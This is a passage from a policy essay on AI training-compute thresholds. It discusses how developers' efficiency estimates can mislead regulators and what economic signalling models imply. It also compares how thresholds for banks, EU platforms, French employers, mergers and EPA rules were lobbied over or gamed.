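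OpenAI measured perplexity on text from its own codebase, so outsiders can't repeat the test. A bigger problem is that perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning. Kaplan made this point using Anthropic's internal capability scores, which appear in the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same pre-training loss, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored worse, at 137 against 149. The methods behind o1 saved a lot of compute when judged by capability, but none when judged by loss.

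In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that capability scores among open-weight reasoning models with equally good perplexity rose 52% as fast as they did among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A multiplier based on perplexity would therefore miss about half of the progress. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

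In the 2026 data, OpenAI's perplexity figures break sharply from their earlier trend, but two broader capability indices do not. The choice of measure may explain this disagreement. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. Until someone settles the question, companies can cite perplexity to make progress look fast or the indices to make it look steady.

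Kaplan also warned that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by adjusting how it trains. This goes further than choosing a flattering benchmark because it changes the result.

The same model can have several accurate compute totals, depending on what is counted. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the group fills in its database, counts a combined multiplication and addition as two operations but notes that some sources count it as one, which can halve the total. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget, according to Epoch AI. The EU's AI Act counts this compute, but the Biden order did not.

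The following totals are for one invented model, which learned partly from a larger teacher.

| What the company counts | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, with multiply-and-add as one operation | 4 × 10^25 |
| Pre-training, with multiply-and-add as two operations | 8 × 10^25 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| The same, plus synthetic data | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| The same, plus the teacher's training | 3.3 × 10^26 |

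The largest total is eight times the smallest, and the American threshold lies between them. California's law would require the company to include reinforcement learning when deciding whether the model is covered. But no statute governs what the company counts in a slide about how efficient its methods have become. If it compares last year's full total with this year's pre-training alone, the difference will look like an efficiency gain.

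An estimate that leaves out reasoning training misses a growing part of the training compute and much of the gain in capability. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training had risen about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute had risen four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as the pre-training of its base model.

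A briefing can distort the estimate by leaving something out. A developer might correctly report that its pre-training methods became 1.6 times as efficient last year, but not mention reinforcement learning, which the regulator didn't know to ask about. If the regulator takes 1.6 as the yearly multiplier for all training, it will lower a threshold of 10^26 to 3.9 × 10^25 after two years. If the true multiplier for all training is 10 a year, the threshold should be 10^24, about 39 times lower.

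### Evidence that companies do this

AI policy experts raised the management of information as a channel of industry influence in more than half of the interviews that Wei and colleagues held with them in January and February 2024. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured. The study also mentions industry attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced, but a company can lobby directly over a threshold without offering any estimate of the multiplier.

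Anthropic's public estimates are slight evidence against the suspicion that companies choose figures to suit their lobbying. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that methods improved about fourfold a year, well below Epoch AI's later best guess of tenfold. Anthropic has since campaigned for a lower threshold, which a higher multiplier would help to justify. But Amodei's guess came before the campaign and may not have covered the same parts of training as Epoch AI's.

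Outsiders have seen these methods of distortion change published estimates. Companies' incentives make it reasonable to infer that they use the same methods on regulators, but so far this is only an inference.

### Why averaging the claims does not help

If one company tells the regulator that the multiplier is 2 and another says 10, the regulator might split the difference. Multipliers compound, so the natural average is the geometric mean, √(2 × 10), or about 4.5. With that multiplier, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 5 × 10^24 after two years.

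The moderate-looking figure of 4.5 contains no information beyond what the companies chose to say. If the second company had said 50, the average would have been 10. Once companies expect the regulator to average their claims, they have a reason to exaggerate. If the first company wants the regulator to settle on 3 while its rival is claiming 10, it should claim 0.9, because √(0.9 × 10) is 3. If the rival wants 6, it should then claim 40. The first company's next claim would be about 0.2, implying that methods were getting drastically worse each year. Only the need to sound plausible limits the two claims.

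Published research does little to limit which multiplier a company can cite in a briefing. A company wanting a low figure could cite the 1.57 that Patel and Han measured on small models, and one wanting a high figure could cite MIRI's weighted average of 60. The geometric mean of the two figures is 9.7, very close to Epoch AI's best guess of 10, but this is a coincidence. The two studies measured different things, so averaging their results does not produce a valid estimate.

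Averaging companies' estimates of the multiplier works when the estimates concern the same quantity and their errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. If one company tells a regulator the multiplier is 2 and another says 10, the regulator should first check whether they are estimating the same thing. One may mean pre-training and the other all of training, in which case both could be right.

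### When an interested party's word is worth something

Economists have studied how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser who wants a different decision. The answer depends mainly on whether anyone can check what the adviser says.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied claims that nobody can check and that cost nothing to make in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An expert knows a fact that a decision-maker does not, and would like the decision-maker to act as if the fact were somewhat different. The decision-maker knows this and discounts what the expert says. Crawford and Sobel showed that the expert can then communicate only in broad categories, which become fewer as the two sides' interests diverge.

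Their standard example places the fact somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and the one it would prefer, and the expert always prefers a decision higher by an amount b. The largest number of categories, N, is the largest whole number for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

When b reaches 1/4, N is 1. The expert's words then carry no information, and the decision-maker does best to ignore them.

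To apply this to the multiplier, suppose the regulator knows only that the true figure is between 2 and 50 (Epoch AI's 80% interval) and considers every value equally likely on a logarithmic scale. A bias of b then means the company wants the regulator to use a figure 25^b times the true one.

| Bias b | Company wants the multiplier overstated by a factor of | Categories it can communicate |
|---|---|---|
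| 0.01 | 1.03 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 1.17 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.24 | 1 (no information) |

With a bias of 0.10, the low category runs from 2 to about 5 and the high category from about 5 to 50. The low category is much narrower because a company that wants a high figure is more believable when it gives a low one. For a company that wants a low figure, the pattern is reversed.

A company's stake in the threshold could give it a much larger bias than these. The adjusted threshold after two years depends on the square of the multiplier, so a company that wants that threshold to be a tenth of what the regulator would set wants the multiplier overstated by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. This exceeds 2.24, so in the model the company could tell the regulator nothing useful. The same is true of a company that wants the threshold ten times higher.

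In some ways, the model makes lying easier than it is in real life. Its expert deals with the decision-maker only once and faces no penalty for lying. A developer that expects to brief the same agency for years has a reputation to protect, and competitors may be able to point out its mistakes. But reputation deters only exaggerations that someone eventually discovers.

A regulator can learn much more from claims that can be checked. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who can prove facts about their goods or stay silent, but cannot lie. Suppose AI developers face the same choice about their training totals, which could be 5 × 10^25, 8 × 10^25, 2 × 10^26 or 5 × 10^26 operations, and every developer wants its model to look small. A developer with the lowest total will prove it. The regulator then knows that a silent developer's total is at least 8 ×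 10^25, so a developer with exactly that total has a reason to prove it too. The same reasoning applies at 2 × 10^26. Only a developer with the largest total stays silent, so the regulator can infer that any silent developer used 5 × 10^26 operations.

This works only if a company loses nothing by proving its claim, and the regulator knows both that the company has the information and which answer the company would prefer. These conditions rarely all hold for AI companies. Publishing a total gives away a trade secret, so even a company with a small model may stay silent. The regulator also can't always tell what a company wants it to believe, since a high multiplier can support either a lower threshold or no threshold at all.

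Briefings about the multiplier are closer to Crawford and Sobel's case, because an agency cannot repeat a frontier developer's experiments and would find it hard to second-guess the developer's choices of baseline and benchmark. Training totals could come closer to Grossman and Milgrom's case, because they can be checked against a cloud provider's records of chips and running time. For now, most totals are secret and nobody outside has checked them.

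### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 operations in training. He said that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some had used considerably less compute. He added that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude and that much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, also says McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing this had a competitive downside.

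He also used the figures to argue for a threshold of 10^25. He said this threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than theirs, and so more Claude models lie between the two thresholds.

The statement gave no total for any model and no method of accounting. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish said in a follow-up post that the figure included reinforcement learning and other later training. It remains unclear whether Anthropic counted synthetic data or the training of teacher models, or accounted for the number format its chips used. "Most" also leaves room for exceptions, which could be the largest and most capable models.

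Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public facts about chips and prices, replied to backslashN on these points. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 series started from a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations on about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. After the statement, he thought 25,000 or so chips was more likely. He noted that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models could still have used more than 10^26 operations, and took 3 × 10^26 as an illustrative figure for Fable 5.0. If the newest methods cut the compute needed to about a third, as he guessed, matching that model would now take about 10^26 operations.

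Nesov's old guess was at least three times too high for any Opus 4 model that McCandlish's statement covers. Errors of this size are normal. Epoch AI gives each estimate in its database a confidence label that represents a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Its 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4 was 1.5 × 10^26, marked as speculative. Taken literally, that label implies a range from about 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^27, which includes both legal thresholds. Epoch AI's note on the model gave a narrower range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which is still too wide to tell whether the model exceeded the American threshold.

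Estimates based on chips depend on what share of the hardware's rated speed a training run achieves, typically 30–50%, and on which number format it uses. Older chips perform 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, so a wrong guess about the format can double or halve the result.

Compute estimates based on benchmark scores have a more awkward flaw, because they already assume a value for the multiplier, and a regulator who used them to calculate it would be reasoning in a circle. The estimator works out how much compute an older model, whose training is known, would have needed to get the same scores. If methods have improved since then, the new model needed less, and the estimate is too high. For example, an outsider who assumes that methods improved threefold in the past year, when they really improved tenfold, will overestimate the model's compute by a factor of 3.3. For this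 reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its benchmark scores, and it advises researchers to exclude such figures from studies of how compute relates to benchmark scores.

McCandlish's claim that outsiders guess too high is therefore believable on technical grounds. It also fits Epoch AI's public list of May 2026, which had no Anthropic model above 10^26. The size of Anthropic's business had suggested that the list was missing some of its models, but the list now looks more complete. The mid-2025 list, which gives the reasons for each estimate, contains no Claude model released in 2026, so it can't be used to test the claim directly.

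The statement seems to go against Anthropic's interest, but it also helps the company, so a regulator has less reason to trust it than an ordinary admission. A company that says it matches its rivals with less compute is telling customers and investors that it has better methods. The statement also supports a bill that Anthropic was already promoting, and it answers David Sacks's charge that the bill's threshold was meant to hurt smaller firms.

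Anthropic would also sacrifice little, because the law would probably cover it at either threshold, and the lower one would mainly add duties for more of its models. The claim that the threshold would affect Anthropic more than most companies is a belief about those other companies, and McCandlish said Anthropic could not see their training data.

The claim about Anthropic's own totals is fairly credible, mainly because it would be risky to invent. Many employees know the figures, and the cloud companies that supply the chips could spot a large discrepancy. The comparison with other developers deserves little weight. The claim that better algorithms caused much of the improvement is plausible, but McCandlish gave no multiplier for it.

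OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face incident because California's SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly, not because of the compute threshold. His argument that relying on a threshold of 10^26 left the incident outside regulation, as IT之家 summarises it, therefore appears to be wrong.

A regulator cannot calculate the multiplier from the statement either. If Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 2025 and a better model used just under 10^26 in 2026, the multiplier was at least 1.5. But if Opus 4 used 5 × 10^25, the low end of Epoch AI's narrower range, the newer model could have used twice as much, and better methods might have contributed nothing to its better performance. Exact compute totals for both models, along with their scores on the same tests, would considerably narrow the range of possible multipliers.

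The statement does weaken one of Sacks's arguments. He had put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed federal threshold of 10^25. If some frontier models used less than 10^26, they used less than ten times the threshold, which is therefore closer to the frontier than he suggested.

It also shows why silence is hard to interpret in this industry. Before December, Anthropic did not publish these totals, and outsiders assumed they were large. Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning would have supported that assumption, but according to McCandlish, the assumption was wrong for most of the year's models. Anthropic had been withholding figures that would have made its models look smaller.

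### Too much information

Receiving more material than it can read can also mislead a regulator. Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, called this "information capture" in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), a paper on how US federal agencies make rules. An agency has to consider the comments it receives, and a court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important one. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to raise every possible objection in full detail, and the agency has no safe way to tell them to be brief. Campaign groups and small firms cannot read it all and gradually drop out, which leaves the agency arguing mainly with the industry, on questions the industry has chosen.

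Industry briefings can overload a regulator with information even if nobody intends it. A careful engineer might send the agency 300 pages, which would take as long to check as 300 pages from a cynical lobbyist. Wei and colleagues, citing Wagner, list information overload among the direct ways an industry can influence policymakers.

Estimates of the multiplier are especially vulnerable to this problem because each one depends on many technical choices. If twelve developers each sent a regulator 40 experiments, and an expert needed two days to check each experiment, checking them all would take 960 working days, or more than four years of one person's time. Even if all 36 staff of the European Commission's evaluation unit worked on nothing else, they would need more than five weeks.

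Wagner's account applies most directly to an American agency that writes binding rules, such as the Commerce Department under the federal drafts. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois still set the threshold themselves and can ignore any submission. But they rely on advice from agencies, which face the same volume of documents and may lack the experts to read them.

Overloading a regulator with information also stops it from treating a company's silence as a sign of unfavourable results. A company that omits its unfavourable experiments risks being asked for them. If it includes them on page 240 of a briefing, it has disclosed everything, but the regulator may still never find them.

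## What happened when other industries lobbied over size thresholds?

Banks, online platforms and employers faced size thresholds before AI developers did, and companies have fought over many of them. Companies have had the most success in legislatures. In 2018, Congress raised the main threshold for strict supervision of American banks fivefold. One of the banks that had asked for a change collapsed less than five years later. Companies have had less success in the European Union's courts, which have rejected most challenges to the thresholds for online platforms.

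### Silicon Valley Bank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was America's main response to the 2008 financial crisis. As the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* explains, it automatically placed every bank holding company with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter rules. No official had to decide that a particular bank was dangerous. These banks had to hold more capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses) and more cash or assets they could sell quickly. They also had to undergo stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a severe recession.

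Critics objected to the $50 billion threshold for much the same reasons that David Sacks objects to 10^25 operations. At a July 2015 hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Richard Shelby called the figure "arbitrary". He worried that it burdened banks whose failure would not spread to others and stretched regulators too thin, according to *Senate Banking on Systemic Importance of U.S. BHCs* (2015), a summary of the hearing by SIFMA, a financial trade association. The committee's senior Democrat, Sherrod Brown, wanted modest changes at most, and only if Congress could point to real problems at banks.

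Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, was approaching $50 billion at the time. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked for a higher threshold that year. According to Fortune (2023), he argued that the existing one would raise customers' costs and "stifle our ability to provide credit", and that a bank that took deposits and lent to growing companies posed no systemic risk. The lobbying effort that followed cost half a million dollars, according to Mother Jones (2023).

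President Trump signed the new law on 24 May 2018. It raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion and freed banks below $100 billion from the stricter rules. The Congressional Research Service counted five domestic banks between $50 billion and $100 billion, and eleven between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply most of the rules individually to those eleven if it saw a risk. Adjusting the old threshold for inflation since 2010 would have raised it to only about $58 billion.

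It is hard to say how much SVB's lobbying contributed. Half a million dollars is a small sum in Washington, and several larger banks had more to gain. The bill passed the Senate by 67 votes to 31, with support from both parties. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators Dodd-Frank is named after, had also sincerely come to think that $50 billion was too low. But by then he had joined the board of Signature Bank, another medium-sized bank, so he also had an interest in raising the threshold.

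SVB had just passed $50 billion in assets when the law changed in 2018, and by early 2022 it had reached $220 billion. Becker later testified that the bank's assets grew by roughly 10% a year from 2015 to 2019 and then by 63% in 2020, as reported in Fox Business' *Former Silicon Valley Bank CEO blames failure on 'series of unprecedented events'* (2023). At 10% a year, growing from $50 billion to $220 billion would have taken more than 15 years, but SVB did it in less than four. The legislators who exempted the bank could not easily have foreseen such rapid growth. They would have even less time to respond to an AI developer's growth, since Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would grow almost fivefold a year.

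SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a large loss. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Signature Bank failed two days later.

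### Would the old rules have saved the bank?

On 28 April, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision of SVB. It blamed the bank's management first. It also found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming, and had not done enough about the weaknesses they did find. Finally, it found that the 2018 law and the Fed's own response to it had reduced standards and encouraged less assertive supervision.

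The old, stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to a passage of the review reprinted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). By the review's calculations, SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets required under the earlier liquidity rule in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023, which would have given supervisors a clear breach to act on. SVB also had no Fed stress test due until 2024.

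*A mea culpa from the Fed*, published by the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, rejects the emphasis on the 2018 reform. It accepts that the managers and supervisors failed but names inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises as the third cause. Other points also support this view. The old liquidity rule let a bank count long-term government bonds as liquid assets, so SVB could have complied and still lost money when rates rose. The stress tests of the time mostly modelled a recession with falling rates, which would have made SVB's bonds more valuable. Few banks could have survived losing $42 billion in deposits in a day.

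Michael Barr, who wrote the review, also had a stake in its conclusions. He had taken over as the Fed's head of supervision in July 2022 from Randal Quarles, who oversaw the 2019 changes, as KQED noted. Blaming those changes suited Barr, who wanted stricter rules. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a blogger who writes about bank regulation called the conclusions about weaker supervision the review's most interesting and also its most "nebulous". Those conclusions concern a change in culture, which is harder to document than a rule change.

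The old rules would probably have exposed SVB's weakness earlier, but it is doubtful that they would have saved the bank. The Fed's decisions also mattered, not only the threshold Congress set. By 2021 SVB had more than $100 billion in assets, and the 2018 law allowed the Fed to apply stricter rules to banks of that size, but the Fed had chosen lighter ones in 2019. Those rules added measures of risk besides size, such as reliance on short-term borrowing from financial markets, but not the share of uninsured deposits, which turned out to be the weakness that mattered.

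This case meets more of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than any of the disputes over compute, because the industry asked for a higher threshold and got it, and a newly exempt bank then failed at great public cost. Even with good evidence and a full official inquiry, it is still uncertain whether the change caused much of the harm. If an AI model just below a compute threshold were involved in an accident, the threshold's role would probably be open to argument too.

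### Platforms that went to court

The EU's two main laws on online platforms both use a threshold of 45 million monthly users, about 10% of the EU's population. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires "very large" platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, such as the spread of illegal content. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how "gatekeeper" companies treat competitors and customers, and also considers a company's size, its number of business users and how long it has met the conditions. Several companies have challenged their designation, each disputing a different part of the measurement.

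**ByteDance**, TikTok's Chinese owner, accepted that it met the DMA's size thresholds but denied that this made it a gatekeeper, as the law presumes. It argued that its high market value came mainly from its business in China, and that TikTok was a newcomer challenging Meta and Google. The EU General Court (2024) dismissed the case in July 2024. *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven*, an analysis of the judgment published by Wolters Kluwer, says the court rejected all three of ByteDance's pleas, which concerned the legal test for gatekeepers, the company's rights of defence and equal treatment.

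ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. At a hearing in May 2026, its lawyer said that 70–80% of TikTok's users also used other platforms, so businesses could reach them elsewhere. The Commission's lawyer answered that particular groups might still depend on TikTok (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). Both statements can be true, because an overall percentage doesn't show which people use only one service.

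On 15 October, an advocate general, who gives the court's judges independent advice, proposed dismissing the appeal. A company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is wrong, which is more than raising doubts but less than near certainty. It must submit all its evidence when it notifies the Commission that it has met the thresholds. If the arguments are good enough, the Commission must open an investigation before rejecting them. In *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, Schrepel (2026) criticised the standard for having no basis in ordinary competition law, where the authority has to prove its case. The court had not ruled when Schrepel wrote.

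The outcome matters for AI because the EU's AI Act also lets a company above the threshold argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The General Court used that word in ByteDance's case, and the advocate general called it "unfortunate". If the Court of Justice agrees with the advocate general, AI developers may argue that "exceptionally" limits exemptions from the 10^25 threshold less than it seems to, although the two laws have different aims.

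**Zalando**, a German fashion retailer, disputed how its users were counted. It sells its own stock and also lets other companies sell through its site, and only the second activity makes it a platform under the DSA. It therefore argued that shoppers who bought only from Zalando should not count, according to Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation*. The Commission counted more than 83 million monthly users, well above the threshold of 45 million. Zalando counted about 31 million, by including users in proportion to the other sellers' share of sales.

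The General Court sided with the Commission in September 2025. Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge* reports that because Zalando could not tell which shoppers had seen the other companies' offers, the Commission could treat every shopper as having seen them. The lack of data therefore counted against Zalando, which could have kept better records.

Zalando still had a reasonable complaint. In 2023 its chief executive told the Financial Times that the Commission had judged Zalando by its "visitors" and other companies by their "users", according to Pinsent Masons. After the ruling, a spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the law was applied unevenly because there was no common counting method. Zalando has appealed, arguing that the court's broad view of third-party content could extend to businesses as varied as media companies and supermarkets (Retail Gazette's *Zalando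 escalates DSA dispute to EU Court of Justice* (2025)).

Amazon had published user numbers above the threshold and did not dispute them (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, 2026). Instead, it argued in *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (EU General Court, 2025) that the threshold violated its property rights, its freedom to do business and the principle of equal treatment, among other things. A German online retailers' association supported the company. The court dismissed the case in November 2025, and both Amazon and the Commission have appealed parts of the judgment.

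Amazon did gain some time by winning a temporary order early in the case, which let it postpone publishing information about its advertisers. The Commission had the order overturned about six months later. The pornography sites that asked for similar orders failed to get them, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a running summary of the cases.

Meta has had the clearest success. In June 2026 the General Court annulled the gatekeeper status of Facebook Marketplace, but the effect was mostly procedural because the Commission had withdrawn that status a year earlier (Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026)). The Commission withdrew it because Marketplace had fallen below 10,000 business users, so Meta gained more from the ordinary application of the threshold than from its lawsuit.

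The courts have been much firmer about these thresholds than Congress was about the $50 billion one, partly because they were deciding a narrower question. Judges consider whether the legislature was allowed to choose 45 million and whether the Commission counted properly, not whether 60 million would be better. Companies that want a different number still have to persuade legislators. An AI company could face both sets of rules at once, since the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the DSA in August 2026.

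### Staying at 49 employees

A company can also avoid a threshold by staying just below it. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws applied to firms with 50 or more employees. These firms had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff, and prepare a formal plan before large redundancies. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen estimated the cost of these rules using administrative data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007.

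Unusually many firms have just under 50 employees, and the number of firms drops sharply at 50. To estimate the cost of the rules from this pattern, the economists used a model in which abler managers run larger firms. Without the rules, the number of firms of each size would follow a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The actual line has a bulge just below 50 and a gap just above it. It is also lower for all larger firms, because the rules make each of them hire fewer people than it otherwise would. The economists could infer how expensive firms think the rules are from the bulge and the size of the drop.

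The economists estimated that the rules were as costly as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP if wages adjust only partly, and at 1.3% if wages are fully flexible. More than half of the larger estimate therefore depends on how far French wages adjust, rather than on firms stopping at 49 workers. The estimates also leave out any benefit to workers from safer workplaces or a say in how the firm operates, so we can't conclude from them that the rules were a mistake.

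Firms may also misreport their size, and this difficulty matters more for compute thresholds. In a 2010 study for France's statistics office, Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier found that the jump at 50 employees was much smaller in payroll records than in the headcounts firms gave in their tax returns. Some firms may therefore have had 50 or more employees and reported fewer. A cluster of companies just below a threshold can mean that they limited their growth, underreported their size, or both, and only an independent record can distinguish these.

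AI developers would give up less than French firms did to stay below a threshold. If a developer cut a planned training run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to just under 10^26, the model would score about 0.03 points lower on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, equivalent to roughly three weeks of progress at the frontier. The developer could soon make that up with better methods. A French firm that stopped at 49 employees had to do without additional workers for as long as it wanted to stay exempt.

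Nobody has shown that an AI developer has done this. Only about a dozen developers are near the main thresholds, too few to reveal a bulge like the one among French firms. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations doesn't help either, because the company did not say how close they came.

### A threshold that moves by formula

American merger law offers an example of a threshold that Congress no longer has to update. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the federal government and wait before completing it. The act originally covered deals above $15 million. In 2000 Congress raised this to $50 million and ordered yearly adjustments, starting in 2005, in line with gross national product (GNP), the total income of the country's residents:

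threshold = $50 million × (GNP in the latest fiscal year / GNP in fiscal 2003).

The Federal Trade Commission recalculates the threshold each January, and for 2026 it is $133.9 million. The formula can also lower the threshold, as it did in 2021, from $94 million to $92 million, after the pandemic had shrunk the economy. That cut required no vote, and there was no official whom companies could lobby to stop it.

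The formula settled the yearly adjustment but not the choices behind it, such as the starting value. Thomas Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) found that after the threshold jumped to $50 million, government investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors increased among them. The yearly adjustments then built on that $50 million starting value.

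Congress also chose which index to use. If it had used consumer prices instead of GNP, the threshold would now be about $88 million, so companies merging for $100 million would still have to notify the government. GNP makes sense if the aim is to cover deals that are large relative to the economy, while consumer prices make sense if the aim is to cover deals of a constant real size.

Companies still try to stay below the line. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart, 2023) found more deals than expected just under the threshold, even though it changes every year. Lobbying has shifted to other parts of the law, including filing fees and the amount of paperwork. In January 2025, the US Chamber of Commerce sued the Federal Trade Commission over a longer notification form. The form determines how much work companies must do when a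 deal is above the threshold, much as the EU's code of practice does for AI developers.

### Why compute is harder to count

These comparisons have limits, because most of the other thresholds use quantities that somebody already counts for another reason.

| Threshold | Quantity | Where the figure comes from | How fast its meaning changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank supervision | Total assets | Audited accounts and regular reports to regulators | A few per cent a year |
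| EU platform laws | Monthly users | The company's own count, which the Commission can challenge | Slowly |
| French labour law | Employees | Payroll and tax records | Hardly at all |
| US merger notification | Value of the deal | The contract between the companies | A few per cent a year |
| AI laws | Training operations | The developer's own calculation | Roughly threefold to tenfold a year |

A bank that understated its assets would have to deceive its auditors, shareholders and tax authorities as well as its supervisor. Training compute isn't recorded by so many outside parties, though a cloud provider knows something about how its chips are used. User numbers are the threshold measure most like training compute, because the company does the counting and can defend more than one answer; Zalando's two totals, for example, differed by a factor of 2.7.

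Good measurement is not enough, however, since supervisors missed how dangerous SVB's balance sheet was even though nobody disputed its size. Regulators can at least get more warning of growth in compute than in bank deposits, because developers plan large training runs in advance, whereas SVB more than tripled in size as its customers deposited more money.

The greatest difference is the speed of change. Between 2003 and 2025, economic growth raised the merger threshold by a factor of 2.7. If training methods improve threefold a year, the capability achievable with a given number of operations changes by the same factor in about eleven months. If they improve tenfold a year, it takes about five months. Congress left the merger threshold at $15 million for 24 years with limited damage, but a compute threshold goes out of date much sooner.

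The merger formula also relies on a number that a government statistics office calculates for other purposes, and no single merging company can do much to change it. No comparable office publishes a compute multiplier, and the best data for estimating one belong to the companies the threshold would cover.

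## How have other regulators coped with facts that only industry holds?

Regulators of air pollution, banks, aircraft and factories have had to rely on information that the companies they supervise produced or paid for. In all four fields, the information or the rules built on it favoured the companies. Regulators have tried several remedies, but only one has gone through a randomised trial. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who chose, paid and checked the pollution auditors of Indian factories, and false reports of compliance fell by about 80% (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

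### Air-pollution rules in the United States

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on toxic emissions based on the cleanest plants in each industry. For existing plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12%. The EPA therefore has to know what equipment each kind of plant uses, how well it works and what it costs, and plant operators know this much better than the agency.

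*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 of these rules, which the EPA issued between 1994 and 2009 for industries ranging from boat building to coke ovens. An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before making it final. The researchers used EPA records to count the agency's contacts with each side before and during the comment period.

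| Average per rule | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of all formal comments | 81% | 4% |
| Share of rules on which the group commented | 100% | 48% |

Industry had about 120 times as many informal contacts as public-interest groups did before the EPA published a proposal. The agency's formal requests for information from companies added another 86 contacts per rule. State regulators, who often wanted stricter rules, had nine.

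The law gives everyone an equal chance to comment on a proposal, but by then the EPA had done most of the work. It spent almost four years on average developing a proposal and only about a year and a half turning it into a final rule. One company official described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation with technical data, and giving it to the agency before the EPA had really started writing its own draft.

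The comments that the EPA considered significant raised about 22 issues per rule, and the agency made about 13 changes in response, 83% of which weakened the rule. The EPA rejected about a third of requests to weaken a rule and more than half of requests to strengthen one. The more comments industry sent, the more often the agency weakened the rule (correlation of 0.56).

The EPA revised 70% of the rules at least once after they became final. Those rules averaged five revisions each, most made without another round of public comment. About 13% of the revisions had titles such as "stay" or "exemption", which suggests they gave companies more time or excused some altogether.

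These counts show who took part, but they are weaker evidence of what industry gained. Wagner and colleagues assumed that any change weakening a rule came from industry, and they could not distinguish large changes from small ones. Their research assistants also often disagreed about how to classify changes that favoured public-interest groups. Some of the weakening may have corrected mistakes, or the EPA may have proposed stricter rules than it wanted because it expected to compromise later. Wagner and colleagues doubted the second explanation, because courts review each objection separately and give an agency no credit for compromising elsewhere.

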